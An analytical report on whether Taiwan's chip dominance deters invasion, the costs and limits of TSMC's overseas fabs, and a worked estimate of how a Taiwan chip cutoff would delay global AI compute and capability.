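Ordinary polls don't show whether people support defending Taiwan because of its chips or for other reasons. In 2021 a Chicago Council survey found that 52 percent of Americans supported using US troops to defend Taiwan, and a 2022 survey by another group found 61 percent in favour of defending it, according to the Global Taiwan Institute (2025). Both surveys were taken during or near the chip shortage, which would fit the experiments, but the institute links the rise in support since 2020 to Americans' growing dislike of China.

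The United States would have to be able to deter an invasion, as well as willing to. The Taipei Times noted in 2023 that the original theory assumed it was fully capable of this. The Brookings paper points to signs that some American policymakers now doubt it. It cites the 2025 National Security Strategy, which concedes that the American military can't maintain the forces to deter China along the first island chain, the line of islands that includes Taiwan, without help from allies. It is unclear what those allies would contribute. If Beijing shares these doubts, America's need for chips will deter it less.

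### Do fabs abroad wear the shield down?

Many people in Taiwan worry that each fab TSMC builds in America gives Washington one less reason to defend the island. *Star Hostage* (2025) argues that the deterrent would be much weaker if TSMC gave up its dominance, and that American support might weaken too. In September 2025, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Taiwan should move half of its chipmaking to the United States. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, refused within days. Asia Times linked the refusal to a public belief that the world's reliance on Taiwanese chips helps protect the island.

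The worry is sound in principle, because if America could get all its chips at home, it would have no chip-related reason to fight. But TSMC plans to keep most of its newest capacity in Taiwan, so the American motive should fade slowly, if it fades at all. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's argument also implies that American independence from Taiwan's fabs would make the island a less tempting target, because China would gain less by stopping them.

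Defenders of the overseas fabs say that investment creates goodwill. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) argues that cooperation on AI and chips could reinforce the shield by deepening America's interest in Taiwan's security. Domino Theory cites arms sales as support, noting that Washington notified Congress of at least 41 new sales to Taiwan between 2017, when talks about an Arizona fab began, and 2024, compared with 27 in the decade before. That is about twice the yearly rate, but China's military pressure on Taiwan was also growing, and the count doesn't reflect the size of the sales. Lin and colleagues provide better evidence, finding that Americans' support for defending a country rose when that country set up advanced chip plants in the United States. They suggest this may reflect a sense of fairness and partnership.

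President Lai Ching-te has adopted a similar message. Speaking at the SEMICON trade show in Taipei on 1 September 2026, he described Taiwan as a democracy that had "stably supplied the global market and kept its promises", and offered to work with other countries to spread risk and build a more resilient supply chain. Taipei Times' *Taiwan's chip prowess built on democracy, Lai says* (2026) also quotes a video message to the same event from Jacob Helberg, an American under secretary of state, who said that "concentration without resilience is a vulnerability". Lai was presenting Taiwan as a partner worth keeping, which is easier to tell Washington than that the world can't do without Taiwan. Trump has accused Taiwan of stealing America's chip business, and a Taiwanese president who boasted about the world's dependence on its chips would only encourage him. But people will usually risk less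 for a reliable supplier than for one they can't replace.

Lyle Goldstein also thinks the investment could bind America to Taiwan, and this alarms him. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, Goldstein (2026) accepts that plants in Arizona should in theory make the United States safer by reducing its dependence on foreign suppliers. But he fears they may come to look like "a large bribe" that gives Americans an economic stake in protecting Taiwan and helps drag them into a war with a nuclear power. He insists that guarding TSMC's Taiwanese fabs can't justify American intervention.

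Goldstein may be right about what America should do, but his fear is hard to reconcile with the erosion argument, since the same fabs can't easily both drag America into a war and remove its reason to fight. Which effect is stronger probably depends on timing. For the next few years Arizona will still rely on Taiwan for research and packaging, so Americans will have a stake in both places. If the Arizona plants ever become self-sufficient, the erosion argument will be stronger than Goldstein's.

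Taiwanese are sharply divided on the question. APARC's *Survey Reveals How Taiwanese Citizens View National Security* describes repeated surveys by Wen-Chin Wu of Academia Sinica, in which some respondents thought TSMC's American investment strengthens deterrence and others thought it gives away leverage. More than half expected the United States to use force if China attacked, though that share fell by about ten percentage points after Trump's election. Defense Priorities argues that the belief that the fabs protect Taiwan has probably helped keep its defence spending low. If so, Taiwan has been relying on other countries' need for its chips instead of on weapons that would make an invasion harder.

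## Can production leave Taiwan, and what does that mean for AI compute?

If a war stopped Taiwan's fabs, the world would have only the chips that other places could make. TSMC is diversifying by adding fabs abroad, which can increase that supply, but its chairman says it can't relocate its main base from Taiwan.

### Chang's case against American fabs

Morris Chang objected to the cost of making chips in the United States. In April 2022, on the Brookings podcast *Can semiconductor manufacturing return to the US?*, he described an American plant that TSMC had run for 25 years. He called it the Oregon plant, though it is just over the state line in Camas, Washington. TSMC had expected costs there to match Taiwan's, an expectation he now called "extremely naive". It changed the managers and engineers and sent people over from Taiwan. Performance improved, but the same product still cost about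 50 percent more to make than in Taiwan. The plant made money, so TSMC kept it, but didn't expand it.

Chang blamed a lack of manufacturing talent. He said America had plenty when he entered the industry in 1955, but from the 1970s such people moved into better-paid work in chip design and finance. He thought this was bad for anyone trying to make chips in America, but not for the country. The US government was planning to spend tens of billions of dollars on subsidies. Chang called the effort "a very expensive exercise in futility", predicting that the subsidies would raise American output somewhat, but at a cost too high to compete.

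Chang put a condition on that phrase moments later. He said he was assuming that there would be no war, and repeated his verdict as "a wasteful and expensive exercise in futility, if there's no war". He said only that in a war everyone would have a lot more than chips to worry about, and didn't argue that American fabs would be useless in one. If Washington wants cheap chips, his figures are a good reason not to build fabs in America. If it wants some chips to keep coming after Taiwan's fabs stop, the extra cost is more like an insurance premium. Chang estimated that cost but didn't discuss whether it was worth paying.

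In December 2022 he spoke in Phoenix at a ceremony marking the arrival of the first machines at TSMC's Arizona fab. "Globalization is almost dead. Free trade is almost dead," he said, according to an unofficial transcript in the technology newsletter Interconnected. He recalled Camas as a dream that had turned into a nightmare, with problems of cost, people and culture. But he said TSMC was far better prepared this time. It had hired almost 600 engineers for Arizona and sent them to Taiwan for a year or more of training before the plant had made any wafers. He said he fully expected it to succeed.

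Three months later, at a forum in Taiwan, Chang said that running a fab in the United States cost at least twice as much as in Taiwan. He had "underestimated" the gap when he put it at 50 percent, the Taipei Times reported.

Chang's view of the economics therefore got worse, and his optimism in Phoenix was probably due in part to the occasion, since President Biden and several of TSMC's biggest customers were there. He did admit in the speech that cost no longer decides where fabs go, though this wasn't entirely new. In April he had said that TSMC went to Arizona "at the urging of the U.S. government". He seems to have still thought that American fabs were a poor bargain, but to have accepted that TSMC would build them anyway.

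### Why the base stays in Taiwan

In 2023, Mark Liu gave the New York Times two reasons why production is hard to move out of Taiwan. TSMC's research staff are there, and construction in Arizona cost at least four times as much as in Taiwan.

The point about research staff is stronger. The engineers who develop a process also have to get it working in the first fab that uses it, and they can do that faster if the fab is nearby. TSMC has trained a workforce in Arizona to run an established process, but it could still need to develop the next one in Taiwan.

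Liu's fourfold figure covers only construction, not the whole cost of a fab. Machines account for most of the total, and a lithography machine costs about the same anywhere. If a fab in Taiwan cost 100, with 75 for machines and 25 for construction, quadrupling the construction cost would raise the total to 175, an increase of 75%.

On the day he became chairman in June 2024, C.C. Wei told reporters that TSMC had talked to customers about moving fabs out of Taiwan, but that this was impossible because 80 to 90 percent of its capacity was there, according to The Star's *TSMC says it has discussed moving fabs out of Taiwan*.

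Relocation is "impossible" if it means moving the existing fabs, but TSMC is growing fast and could shift its base by building new fabs elsewhere. If Taiwan has 85 percent of TSMC's capacity now and the total doubles, 85 percent of the new capacity would have to go abroad for half of the total to end up outside Taiwan. If only 30 percent went abroad, roughly the proportion in TSMC's current plans, Taiwan would still have more than three quarters of the total. TSMC could therefore relocate over many years, but it has chosen not to.

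TSMC's view of how many fabs the world needs has changed a lot since then. The Star's report, which came from Reuters, also said that Sam Altman of OpenAI had discussed building roughly three dozen fabs with TSMC. TSMC's officials feared they couldn't keep that many busy, and Wei called Altman "too aggressive for me to believe". By October 2026 TSMC had nearly 20 plants under construction, and Wei was telling analysts that he didn't want to leave any business for others, according to 张.

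Wei says customers come first when TSMC decides to build abroad. At the shareholders' meeting in June 2026, he listed customers' requests, market demand, local government support and the ability to run the plant efficiently, in that order, and said there were no other considerations, the Liberty Times reported. Chang's account of the first Arizona fab gives the American government a much larger role. On the day of the meeting, Wei also said that Washington kept encouraging TSMC to invest, though he described his customers' growth as frightening, according to CNA. TSMC probably went to Arizona for political reasons, and AI demand has since made staying and expanding much easier to justify.

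### What the overseas fabs cost TSMC

Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, no longer looks like the main problem in Arizona. TSMC said in January 2025 that its first fab there was getting yields comparable to those in Taiwan on its 4-nanometre process. TSMC still has to show that its second fab can do the same at 3 nanometres.

Starting up overseas fabs reduces TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for production. In October 2026 its finance chief, Wendell Huang, expected this to take nearly 2 percentage points off the margin for the year, according to 张's transcript. He expected the reduction to grow to 3 or 4 points over the next few years as more American fabs start up. In July TSMC had forecast 2 to 3 points for the early stages, so the October estimate for the year was at the low end of that range.

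Two percentage points of third-quarter revenue is about $0.9 billion, which TSMC can easily afford. Its gross margin was 59.5 percent in the third quarter of 2025, according to the *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), and 66.4 percent a year later, even though its Arizona operations were expanding.

This doesn't show that Chang was wrong about costs, because the overseas fabs are still a small part of the company. If, for illustration, they brought in 10 percent of revenue, and margins were 68 percent in Taiwan and 66 percent for the whole company, the overseas margin would be 48 percent. Production would then cost 52 cents per dollar of sales abroad and 32 cents in Taiwan, or about 60 percent more abroad if prices were the same.

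TSMC probably doesn't charge the same price for foreign and Taiwanese wafers. Wei said in October that the price of a wafer depends partly on where TSMC makes it, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*, a Taiwanese news report. If customers pay a fifth more for the foreign wafers in this example, those wafers cost nearly twice as much to make. If the overseas fabs bring in only 5 percent of revenue, the cost is more than double even at equal prices. Chang's estimates of 50 percent and 100 percent fit TSMC's figures about equally well.

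Chang's forecast looks weaker on competition. He expected expensive American fabs to lose out to factories like TSMC's, but the Arizona fabs are TSMC's own, and its customers can't get enough chips anywhere. If demand slumped, TSMC would have a good commercial reason to run its cheaper Taiwanese fabs first, and customers who wanted American production as insurance might have to pay extra for it.

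### How much supply would survive a cutoff

TSMC's customers want factories outside Taiwan, but they don't talk as if they could do without the island. When AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, visited Taipei in October 2026, reporters asked whether she and her Taiwanese partners were working on contingency plans for a conflict. She answered that geographic diversity was good for business but that Taiwan was "absolutely critical" to the supply chain, according to Newtalk's *談台海衝突應變 蘇姿丰* (2026). She praised the Arizona fab's performance and said AMD now plans capacity with its partners three to five years ahead, up from one or two. Su was about to visit TSMC, so she had reason not to talk about doing without it. But AMD's products do depend on TSMC's wafers and packaging, and she said the industry needs more packaging capacity.

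Chenming Hu, a former chief technology officer of TSMC, said the same month that customers everywhere want a second source of supply and that TSMC is investing in Arizona in response, 三立新聞網 reported. But the Arizona site belongs to TSMC, so it does not give customers a second supplier. It would still make chips if a blockade closed Taiwan's ports, but it relies on the Taiwanese organisation for new processes and experienced engineers. Hu has also argued that the United States should help Intel stay in advanced manufacturing, which would provide a source independent of TSMC.

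Samsung and Intel are the obvious alternatives. An analyst on TSMC's July 2026 call said that several American companies were already talking to them. Wei replied that government money was nice to have but that technology, manufacturing and customers' trust mattered more. He has an interest in saying so, but customers do design each chip for one foundry's process. In the first year of a cutoff, spare capacity at Samsung and Intel would therefore mostly help customers that had already prepared a design for it.

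Packaging is a separate limit. If factories outside Taiwan could make 20 percent of the wafers for AI chips but package only 10 percent of the chips, the world would get 10 percent of its normal supply of finished chips. TSMC's planned American packaging plants would ease this limit, and so would Intel's packaging technology. Wei said in July that Intel's technology looked good and that he hoped it would succeed.

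There would not be much of a stockpile either. Wei said in July that TSMC checks the progress of its customers' data centres, down to the buildings and racks, to make sure its chips are used rather than stored. This is sensible during a shortage, but it leaves few spare chips for a war. TSMC itself held 82 days of inventory in the third quarter, but much of a chipmaker's inventory is unfinished wafers, and most of those would be in Taiwan.

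Chips are also the main shortage AI companies face. In January, TSMC's management told analysts that its wafers, not electricity, were the main bottleneck for AI, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. A pause in deliveries would therefore be noticed quickly, whereas it could go unnoticed for a while if something else were holding data centres back.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the world has 100 units of AI compute installed and that the stock doubles every year. It would normally gain another 100 units over the next year. Now suppose that a war stops 90 percent of that new supply, a reasonable assumption given how much of the world's leading-edge production and packaging is in Taiwan.

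Only 10 new units arrive, so the stock ends the year at 110. On the normal path it would have reached 110 after about 0.14 years, or seven weeks. The world is therefore about 0.86 years behind.

The table varies the length of the outage and the share of supply made elsewhere. It assumes that the other producers keep growing at the normal rate and that no chips wear out.

| Length of outage | Normal stock | 10 percent made elsewhere | 30 percent made elsewhere | 50 percent made elsewhere |
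|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 141 | 104 (0.44 years behind) | 112 (0.33 years) | 121 (0.23 years) |
| 1 year | 200 | 110 (0.86 years behind) | 130 (0.62 years) | 150 (0.42 years) |
| 2 years | 400 | 130 (1.62 years behind) | 190 (1.07 years) | 250 (0.68 years) |

Raising the share of production outside Taiwan from 10 to 30 percent cuts the delay from a one-year outage by about three months. That is useful, though perhaps less than people expect from spending hundreds of billions of dollars. Diversification helps more in a long outage, where it saves more than six months out of two years.

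The delay also depends on whether the fabs survive. If Taiwan's fabs resumed production after one year and delivered everything originally planned for the second, the stock would reach 310 instead of 400, and the delay would shrink to about 0.37 years. That is roughly the best case for a blockade that ends with the fabs in working order. If the war had destroyed them, the delay would keep growing until they were replaced.

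The delay depends little on the doubling time. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If the world's whole stock grew that fast, a one-year outage with 10 percent of production elsewhere would leave it 0.83 years behind, almost the same as before. But the missing compute would more than double, from 90 units to about 205.

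### Why a lost year of chips isn't a lost year of AI

The installed chips would keep running, and the leading labs could try to get a bigger share of them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. In the example, labs that start with 25 of the 100 units would normally expect to have 50 a year later. To get 50 out of 110, they would need about 45 percent of the total, and they would have to outbid everyone else for it. Epoch AI finds that demand for AI services is already growing much faster than the capacity to provide them. A lab might well train a better model during the outage but have too few chips to offer it to many people.

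Algorithms would also keep improving, so each chip could do more. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He adds that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates have typically been too high.

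*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, 110 units of compute after a year of outage could do the work of 660 units at the start. Without the outage, there would be 200 units doing the work of 1,200. Chips and algorithms together would normally multiply effective compute by 12 in a year, so by this measure the outage would delay AI capabilities by about three months, even though it would delay compute by more than ten.

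Three months is too optimistic, though, because researchers need chips to improve the algorithms. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains that researchers without compute can't find out which of their ideas work. In Tadepalli's formula, the speed of software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. If research compute falls behind in proportion to the total stock in the example, and labour doesn't change, software progress is about 24 percent slower than normal by the end of the year and about an eighth slower on average over the year. The sixfold gain becomes a little under fivefold, and the capability delay grows from three months to about four.

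Even that may be too low. AI models now do some of the research, and they run on the same scarce chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also finds that some of the best ideas work well only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, made large training runs 10 to 50 times more efficient, but some ideas of this kind help little or not at all in small runs. Researchers short of chips would have trouble discovering or recognising the next such idea. Epoch AI's example of progress under constraint is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose final training run took only 2.8 million chip-hours despite American export controls. The example is encouraging, but DeepSeek could borrow ideas from foreign labs with plenty of compute, and most of those labs would also be short of it in a Taiwan cutoff.

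Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, come closest to saying that a delay in compute delays capability by the same amount. They study time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long those tasks take people. In their model, investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, and the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of compute. If that held exactly during the example's outage, progress would fall to about a seventh of its normal speed and the capability delay would be the full 0.86 years. But their result describes steady trends over several years, and in a sudden cutoff labs would still have a backlog of ideas to test on the chips they had. Their model also assumes that AI cannot speed up its own development through software alone, though some forecasters now expect that it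 will.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping research on AI capabilities at 15 percent of a company's compute from January 2027, down from 64 percent in their sample accounts for a company. They roughly estimate that the cap would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid self-improvement by AI, by about a year. A chip cutoff would force a much smaller cut in research in its first few months, since labs would keep every chip they had and could choose to serve fewer customers.

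An outage of a year or less seems more likely to delay AI capability by roughly three to six months than by a full year, though a lab that had counted on a large delivery of chips could fare much worse than its rivals. In a longer outage, labs would use up their backlog of ideas and old chips would start to fail, so the delay in capability would come closer to the delay in compute.
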